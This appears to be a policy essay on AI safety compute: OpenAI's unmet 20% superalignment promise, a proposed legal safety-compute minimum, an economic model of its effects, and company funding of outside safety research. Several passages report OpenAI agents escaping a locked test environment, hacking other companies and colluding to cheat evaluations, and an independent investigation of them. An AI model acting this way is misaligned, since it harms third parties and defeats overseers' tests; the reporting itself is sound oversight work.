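OpenAI has a point about the other teams. It wrote in a 2023 post that it expected "many teams to contribute", and the 20% was for a research problem, with the new team as the company's main bet on solving it. But in the same post, OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on making current models safe, such as preventing misuse and reducing bias. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would change what OpenAI had promised and make the target much easier to reach.

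The defence works only if other teams were using a lot of compute on the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI has published nothing to show that they were, and by August 2024 it had fewer people for such work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one former employee's estimate of staff numbers rather than compute, but it makes it less likely that the missing compute had gone to similar research elsewhere in the company.

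### Was there enough compute?

OpenAI was certainly short of chips, but it could have kept its promise without buying more, because the 20% applied only to compute it had already secured. Keeping the promise would have slowed its work on products and capability research, which OpenAI had publicly chosen to accept. The team needed a promise in the first place because compute was scarce.

A more persuasive version of this defence is that a slow start made sense. A team of 25 may not have been able to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year, and its plan needed the most compute later, once there was an automated researcher to run. But this doesn't explain why executives turned down requests that the team did make. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker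 model controlled a stronger one.

Murati's reported remark is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. If the commitment was never realistic, the problem began when OpenAI announced it, and the company was wrong to assure senators in 2024 that it was still keeping the commitment. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that OpenAI benefited from the promise whether or not it delivered the chips.

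### Why nobody could hold OpenAI to it

OpenAI did not clearly define the total that the fifth would be taken from, so nobody could work out how many chips the team should have. It also set no schedule, so until July 2027 it could answer any complaint by saying that the rest would come later. An annual minimum would have let the team show in 2024 that OpenAI was behind.

OpenAI also did not commit to publishing what it spent. Anthropic's 6% estimate shows that a company can produce such a figure. An outside auditor would still have had to check OpenAI's figure, because otherwise OpenAI would have decided for itself which projects counted as safety. The auditor would have needed access to the company's allocation records, which only insiders could see.

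OpenAI faced no set penalty either. It lost some public trust over the promise and may have lost some staff, but only after the team had gone without the compute for months and people had risked their shares to talk about it. Until then, the team's main protection was Sutskever's influence. Every quarter the team had to compete for chips with teams whose work brought in money, and the executives who decided who got them were also responsible for keeping the promise.

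These gaps reinforce one another, because an auditor can't check a percentage without knowing what it is a percentage of, and nobody can fairly impose a penalty without an audited figure and a date. A legal minimum for safety compute would have to settle the same points. Stricter terms might well have led OpenAI to promise less, but 5% with proper reporting would have helped the team more than what it reportedly got.

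### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI has recently become more open about its compute, but it still doesn't publish a share for safety or alignment research. In August 2026, it announced a 20% overhead for safety monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this is a percentage of the inference compute being monitored (compute used to run models rather than train them), not a share set aside for research. The figure matches the 2023 promise by coincidence, and it applies to a much smaller amount of compute. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would use another 2% of the total.

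After tightening security in its research systems, the company had to move many projects into safer environments before they could resume. It said in the same month that safety and alignment projects would go first. This helps researchers who are waiting for access, but outsiders can't tell from this how much compute those researchers get.

OpenAI released more detailed figures in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, on 7 August because of early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when a company restricts one use of compute, the compute naturally moves to others. Safety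 researchers therefore can't count on getting the chips that a slowdown frees unless the company reserves some for them. The figures also show that OpenAI can track its chips by type of model from week to week, so it should be able to estimate how many go to alignment research.

The team's four years end in July 2027, and the problem it set out to solve remains open. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Nobody knows whether a full fifth of the 2023 compute would have changed that.

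## A proposed legal minimum of computing power for safety

OpenAI had promised its alignment team compute, but no law required it to provide any. The most detailed plan for such a law is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require companies with frontier models, the most capable in existence, to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

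### The letter that prompted the plan

The plan was a response to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

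The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Jan Leike, who once led the OpenAI team that ran short of chips, signed as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By one count on the day of its release, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists these names and numbers and reprints the letter.

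A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a security test. Sam Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, and they gave no figures for compute. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that they were understating the danger. The mild wording let people with very different views sign, but it did not specify what pacing would involve. The AI Futures Project spent about a week on an answer and calls its proposals tentative.

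### What companies would have to do

The AI Futures Project describes four policies, roughly in order of difficulty. The government could begin with a temporary pause. It could then either set minimums for safety compute or let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Eventually it could cap the risk of catastrophe that each company runs, as estimated by outside assessors.

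The compute minimums would greatly change a company's priorities. The table compares the minimums with the split Gan assumes for a company working at full speed.

| Use of compute | Gan's assumed split | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | At most 5% |
| Safety research | 5% | At least 25% |
| Outside customers | 45% | At least 70% |

The customer minimum accounts for most of the slowdown, because chips being used to answer customers' questions aren't training a stronger model. It also lets companies keep earning money. The safety minimum then takes most of the remaining compute. If a company used exactly 70% of its compute for customers, safety would get at least 25 of the other 30 percentage points, or at least 83% of research compute. That is far more than the one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for or the 6% that Anthropic estimated for itself.

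The AI Futures Project gives 70% and 25% only as examples. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, which it considers low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect used it all for capability research. It also recommends trials at 5–20%. It is confident that companies should be slowed sharply once they reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow companies sharply before then, but they all support a moderate trial now.

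### Enforcement by publication

A safety minimum runs into the same relabelling problem as a one-third share of budgets, and a regulator would know less than the company about what each project was for. The AI Futures Project's solution is to make companies publish the work, so that auditors don't have to classify it. Enforcement would go roughly like this:

1. The company identifies the computing jobs that it counts towards the safety minimum.
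2. It publishes the results of all those jobs, along with the code. It can withhold only the kinds of code that already have approval as exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more appeal to outside auditors. The auditors decide case by case, but they must make sure that any progress in capability comes out.
4. The auditors, who have access to the full records, check that the company has used enough compute and published the work.
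5. The government raises the minimum from 5% towards 25% if the research is improving safety without improving capability too much.

Suppose a company uses $10 million of its safety compute to find a faster way to train models. If it kept the method secret, the lead over its rivals might be worth $50 million. But if it has to publish, its rivals can use the method too, and the company has spent $10 million helping them. It would do better to keep such projects within the 5% that it can use privately. Publication also lets outsiders spot obvious abuse, such as a large training run for a new product that the company has counted as safety.

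This removes most of the gain from disguised capability research, though probably not all of it. A company with more chips than its rivals could still benefit more from a method that everyone knows, and would have a head start in using it. The incentive also only discourages companies from doing capability research with their safety compute; it doesn't encourage them to do good safety research. A company could fill its quota with dull, repetitive experiments and publish every one, and auditors who checked only for publication would have to accept them.

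Publishing research would still make the auditors' work easier. In the Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes preparing a report on risks at AI companies. METR had to justify each request for information in advance, and the companies could redact what they had shared. The evaluator argues that if research were public, outsiders could simply look at it. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful because they have the expertise to spot a violation and a motive to report it.

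The evaluator was discussing a more radical idea, publishing nearly all AI research, which was part of the AI Futures Project's earlier plan for an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* describes that plan. Publishing nearly everything would destroy very valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. Publishing only safety research would sacrifice much less, but outsiders would learn little about the other 75% of a company's compute.

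Auditors would have to inspect privately the share of compute that goes to customers. A company could evade the legal minimum for safety compute by selling compute to a friendly firm, which would generate training data and sell it back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on any data they retain from serving customers.

### Why publication might weaken the research

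The AI Futures Project worries most that publication will make safety research less realistic. The best way to test whether a company's newest model hides its intentions may be to experiment with the code and methods that produced it. If publishing those experiments would reveal trade secrets, researchers may use an older model or a simplified copy instead and miss the problem. The exceptions for sensitive code are meant to reduce this risk, but each one also gives a company a way to hide capability research.

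This is a serious weakness, because research on the newest systems is the kind that outsiders are least able to do. The AI Futures Project says it is unsure which design is best, and it considers another one competitive, in which companies would keep their safety research private while auditors verified that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would allow realistic experiments, but it would bring back the judgements that publication was supposed to avoid. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* mentions the idea of a safety minimum favourably but warns about the "obvious problems" of defining safety work. That warning applies most strongly to the private version.

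A trial at 5% is a sensible way to choose between the designs. It could show whether researchers avoid experiments on current models when they have to publish, and how often they ask for redactions.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that fixed shares of compute would slow AI at the right time. Most of the delay would come while models are still fairly weak, but extra time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A cap on risk could be stricter at that stage, but it would be harder to check than shares of compute because it would depend on assessors' opinions. Companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use their opinions to punish a company it disliked.

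### Who should give up the compute?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during a "takeoff period" to compare taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The period starts when AI can do all of the company's software engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

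Capability advances at this pace:

pace = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

*F* is the capability reached so far, *K* is the company's total compute, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. *φ*(*F*) is research productivity, which rises tenfold during the period because better models do research faster. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly the pace depends on compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so the pace depends on the square root of research compute.

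If the company halves the share of its compute that goes to research, its pace therefore falls to 1/√2, or about 71%, of what it was. If it does this for the whole takeoff period, it finishes 4.1 months later. The delay would be 7.5 months if its total compute weren't growing, but a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns some things just by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

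Some of the danger builds up with each month that a capable model exists, and some comes with each gain in capability, however long that gain takes. The sum of these dangers is the total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^−*H*. A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

Only a cut in capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time. The delay also prolongs the world's exposure to existing models. Near the best constant split, the extra research time matters more than the longer exposure, so taking a percentage point of computing power from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers.

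The delay makes customers wait both for better models and for the compute that the company no longer needs for capability research after the takeoff period. This second cost depends on how much compute customers could use then. The table shows the effect of moving one percentage point of compute into safety. Gan measures the cost in units of an index of customer service, not in money.

| Source of the compute | Share customers could use afterwards | Hazard removed | Cost in services | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
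|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 95% | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research | 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options if customers could use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. If they could use more, they would lose a lot from the delay caused by cutting research, and it would be better to take the compute from them at the start. If they could use less, they would lose little from a delay, and the company should also cut capability research.

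### What the extra safety work achieves

In Gan's main results, customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. The compute for safety comes entirely from compute that would have served customers, and capability research keeps its 50% share.

| Safety share | Catastrophe risk, high case | Catastrophe risk, low case |
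|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows. The company also gives up less by spending early, because it has fewer chips then and its models are less useful to customers.

These figures are not forecasts. The 75% is an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its cap on risk. The 25% comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan gets the low case by scaling down the hazard from the high case, so it isn't separate evidence that safety spending works. In both cases the best rule removes about half of the total hazard.

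The effectiveness of safety research is an assumption too. In the AI Futures Project's example, strict regulation lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and infers from it how effective safety research must be. If such a pause would lower the risk only to 50%, the best rule in the table would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continued, a constant rule with the same budget left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

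The comparison between customers and capability research depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, but not on the starting risk. If it loses value faster than Gan assumes in the baseline, the threshold rises above 100%, and the company should take compute from capability research no matter how much customers could use. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of the company's compute.

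Some companies may already be past that point. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a company like this should take safety compute from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's everyday use of its models, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

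### The proposed minimums in the same model

Gan's best rule in the main case leaves capability research at 50%, while the AI Futures Project would cut it to 5% and give customers more than they had before. The drop from 75% to 51% is therefore weak evidence of what the proposed law would achieve.

The pace equation gives a rough idea of the delay. Cutting the research share from 50% to 5% multiplies the pace by √0.1, or about 0.32. If compute still doubled every six months, the takeoff period would last about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. With this spillover, the period would last about 28 months.

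The difference between a 10-month and a 15-month delay matters because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The comparison is rough, since American companies would still be advancing, only more slowly. But it suggests that 5% for capability research is close to the lowest share the United States could sustain alone, even on the proposers' own estimates.

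The two proposals also seem to disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project would gradually raise the safety share from 5% to 25%, while Gan finds that it should start high and fall. They are compatible if the increase happens before the takeoff period starts. Otherwise, companies would devote the smallest share of their computing power to safety in the months when safety research is most valuable. This is a good reason to begin the trial soon.

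### Cost and foreign competition

Slower progress could delay medical cures and reduce economic growth, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress. They add that limiting the speed of automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because much of the compute would go to running existing models, which more people could then use.

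How much this makes up for the loss depends on demand. Anthropic has told investors that customers have historically wanted more compute than it could supply. But paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in early 2026, and 70% would be a large increase. Prices might have to fall a long way before customers used that much.

A legal minimum would hold back all American companies together, the advantage Hinton saw in a compulsory one-third, but not companies in China. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that the plan would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project's reply to the general objection is that China might adopt similar rules because it also wants safe AI, and that experience at home would help the United States negotiate a treaty. Without similar rules in China or a treaty, American companies could speed up again before they lost their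 lead.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer, about a year, if American companies stopped advancing, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, and they would have less to copy. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government, so racing ahead could give China the same capabilities soon afterwards.

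These are reasonable arguments for a short slowdown, but the one-year estimate is a judgement by people who favour the policy. The plan to speed up again also requires the government to notice in time that the lead is disappearing. Publishing safety research would give Chinese companies any capability advances that came with it.

An agreement with China would remove much of this difficulty, but each side would have to check how the other was using its chips. Possible methods include measuring a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and running one. Fist and colleagues say none of the verification technology is mature, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world are working on it. For now, a reliable agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

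### Whether auditors could get in

The plan relies on auditors having nearly the same access as employees, which today happens only where companies allow it. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings are harmless, then withdraw when an audit threatens its training plans. One compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. The commenters are anonymous, but METR's experience with redactions supports their point.

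A law could give auditors the same right in AI companies. The AI Futures Project says the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, but one reader disputed this. No statute covers how companies divide their compute, and the closest emergency powers exist for other purposes. The reader estimated that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years, which would probably be too late on the AI Futures Project's timeline.

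Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is true of short-term measures, but a system of auditors, exceptions and appeals would be hard to set up that quickly. The stronger reply is that companies can start a trial voluntarily while Congress works on a law. So far they have agreed to less. Six AI and chip companies accepted independent auditors in an accord with the White House in September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord sets no share of compute for safety.

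### A version that waits for danger

Fist and colleagues propose a conditional approach, which avoids most of the cost if the danger never appears. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to safety work, including defences against misuse, or to spreading the use of existing AI.

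The thresholds could concern what a model can do or how fast models are improving. Fist and colleagues give the example of an AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to prepare guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability and safety research, and how to shift them without ruining the companies. Fist and colleagues give no percentages, and they don't think current automation justifies such a shift yet.

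The proposal by Fist and colleagues is closer to the compute minimum than it first appears, since the AI Futures Project also ties its strongest measures to a milestone. The main difference is that, before the milestone, the AI Futures Project wants companies to practise with a small minimum, while Fist and colleagues want the government to plan.

Planning for a legal minimum is less burdensome than imposing one, and it makes sense for anyone who doubts that AI research will speed up much. But a threshold only helps if somebody notices a company crossing it while there is still time to act. Fist and colleagues ask how long policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential. They also want companies to publish how they divide their compute, but would not legally require it. Without those figures, the government could order a shift towards safety and be unable to tell whether it had happened.

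## Company money for outside researchers

A legal minimum for safety compute would keep the research inside the companies, where managers choose the questions. Companies can also pay universities, charities and small research groups to do the work. Outsiders are freer to publish bad news, and they can study problems that no company has a commercial reason to study. But someone has to choose which outsiders get the money, and a company that pays for research can influence it without asking for a particular answer.

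### Three funds compared

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund began that October with more than $10 million from the four companies and charitable donors such as Schmidt Sciences, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum doesn't break the total down by donor. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page from a grants database, lists $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit. It also lists grants to four universities, of about $520,000 to $950,000 each, for "superalignment" research, the focus of a team that OpenAI closed in 2024.

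The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so an association of AI companies now manages a fund whose purposes include independent testing of those companies' models. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 new grantees, who share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a "rigorous review process" for the 100 or so proposals but doesn't name the reviewers. About a year passed between the call for proposals and the announcement, a long time in this field.

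The Alignment Project is a British-led fund with a wider mix of donors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also support it, as do several charities and government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. AISI does not give the companies' combined contribution.

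The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 of them on criteria such as relevance and feasibility, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" assessed the full proposals, and 60 got grants. Each project can get up to £1 million, and occasionally more. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that were not funded may have been weak, but judging by these numbers, the field could probably use somewhat more money than this fund had. The numbers aren't evidence that it could use a hundred times as much, which is closer to what a set-aside of one-third would provide.

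Some conflicts of interest remain under government management. Yoshua Bengio is on the project's advisory board, and a non-profit he founded, LawZero, received one of the grants. The board also includes a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research, a safety research group, according to the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The advisers guide the fund's research priorities, but AISI doesn't say that they vote on individual grants. In a field this small, good advisers will often know the applicants. AISI could deal with this by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

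One of the grants also funds work that could clearly make AI more capable. Researchers at Stanford will test a training method whose results are easier to predict, which might help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also study whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance, which an AI company would want even if it did not improve safety.

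The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has far more money than either fund. In spring 2026, its chair promised at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI, is in charge of the foundation's AI grants.

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 is about $108 million a day. The table shows how long each fund would cover the bill at that rate.

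| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over $10 million since 2023 | £27 million (about $36 million) | At least $1 billion in a year, for all its causes |
| Anthropic's compute bill | About 2 hours | About 8 hours | About 9 days |
| Who chooses grantees | The companies' association | A government institute, with expert reviewers | The Foundation |
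| Control of publication | Not stated with the grants | Not stated with the grants | Not stated with the pledge |
| Results so far | Two rounds of grants | 60 grants in its first round | Large grants, mostly outside AI safety |

It is too early to judge any of these funding programs by the research they support. The Alignment Project made its first grants in February 2026, and alignment experiments can take more time to plan, run and write up than has passed since then.

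The lack of any statement about publication is easier to criticise, because a funder can provide one in a sentence. OpenAI itself did so in November 2026, when it gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children. *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive findings.

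### How much of the billion is for model safety

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for other causes. Taylor divides the $1 billion among life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes and "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with the dangers of AI. Model safety is only one part of AI resilience, and covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting faults.

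The Foundation has not given a separate figure for model safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and model safety. An equal split among the four would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than the total for the Alignment Project, but nothing suggests that the split is equal.

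Other announcements account for some of the rest. The Foundation gave $100 million to its first life sciences programme. It also gave more than $125 million to medical datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Together with the resilience grants, this comes to about $405 million.

By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It appears to have kept its promise on the total, at least in approvals. Roughly $600 million of that is outside the announcements above, and some of it may be for model safety. A fair guess is that model safety gets tens of millions of dollars a year, but the true figure could be several times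 higher. As with OpenAI's promise of compute, outsiders can see the large total but not the part that matters for safety research.

Even the full $1 billion pledge is only about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. A tax filing put those assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, a year in which the Foundation gave away about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would give more than $8 billion a year.

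### Money tied to AI share prices

The Foundation can't spend $167 billion, because almost all of it is a stake in OpenAI. It held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose nearly $17 billion, about seventeen times its pledge for the year. It could still make grants after such a loss, but it has a reason to care about OpenAI's share price. If it paid for a study that found a serious fault in OpenAI's models, its own assets might shrink.

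Much more money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to go public, after which employees and founders could sell their shares and donate the proceeds. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give almost $40 billion a year. Fortune (2026), in an article on the giving habits of AI workers, cites a lower estimate of about $300 billion over several years. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even under the higher estimate, annual giving would rise by only about 6%.

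Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Some AI workers care more about other causes, and one campaign among them raised $2.3 million for farm animals. But 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, over ten times the Alignment Project's total, so a modest interest in safety among the new donors would greatly increase outside researchers' budgets.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on how highly investors value AI companies. The argument works better as a forecast than as a description of current funding. Redwood Research, her main example, received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. Most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a cofounder of Facebook before any AI company went public, and his wife,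 Cari Tuna.

Stan is right to worry about the next wave, though. If a serious accident made investors doubt that AI companies were safe to own, share prices would fall, donors would have less to give, and outside researchers would lose income when the public most needed them. Donors could reduce this risk by selling some of their shares early and investing the money in something unrelated to AI. That would also weaken their financial interest in what the researchers found.

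### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

Redwood's grant also paid for work other than papers. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without charitable money. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of another likely source of funding. Governments have struggled to keep specialist staff, and a group that depended on fees from AI companies would find it difficult to criticise those companies.

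Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and its only participant, took part as a contractor to METR, according to METR's version of the report. Fortune (2026) reported that the report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own account to 37.

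OpenAI didn't pay the outside researchers. They worked at its offices for six days and read transcripts of what the agents had done, including more than a thousand unredacted ones. They also used about $400,000 of credit from OpenAI to run AI models for the analysis, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The credit shows how much the work cost and how far it relied on OpenAI's cooperation, though it wasn't income for the researchers.

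The terms also limited what the investigators could examine. They concentrated on one week in July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

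Because of the redactions, Wijk and colleagues put a statement at the top saying that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is a clever safeguard. Although readers can't see what OpenAI removed, they can tell whether the investigators thought it mattered, and censoring that statement would have embarrassed OpenAI. The report was detailed and unflattering, so the arrangement left the investigators considerable freedom. Coefficient's charitable funding made them financially independent of OpenAI, but they still needed OpenAI to give them access, and no amount of funding could have forced it to.

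### Whether sponsors influence results

The best evidence on sponsored research comes from medicine, where companies have paid for studies of their own products for decades. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was for Cochrane, an international network that combines the results of medical research.

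Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The data on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

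The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of quality. They were about as good at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them, and better at hiding who had received which treatment. The influence must therefore have come from somewhere else. Without any researcher falsifying anything, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poor dose of a good one, choose a measure on which its drug does well, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

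A selection effect could explain some of the difference. Companies know a lot about their drugs before paying for an expensive trial, so they may sponsor trials only of drugs that are likely to work. But this can't easily explain the results when companies test their drugs against each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) looked at trials that compared newer drugs for psychosis. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug, even though the three drugs in the title can't all be better than one another.

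Studies of AI have mostly measured how common company money is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at four leading North American universities. Of the 83 whose funding it could establish, 48 (58%) had received grants or similar support from large technology companies. In a smaller group who worked on the ethics of AI, the figure was also 58%, and it rose to 97% when the study counted past jobs, internships and other ties.

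Company funding is less common across the field as a whole, though it has grown. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. The industry-funded papers mostly cited other industry-funded work, and this tendency grew over time. This may be because company money pulls researchers towards a narrower set of questions, or only because companies fund research on subjects that other companies also care about.

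Neither study shows that the money changed anyone's findings. To show that, researchers would have to compare sponsored and independent studies of the same question, as the Cochrane review did, and AI safety probably has too few studies for a comparison on that scale. The medical evidence applies best to tests of particular models, where a company has an obvious interest in the result, and less well to work such as a mathematical theory of alignment, which doesn't make any product look better or worse.

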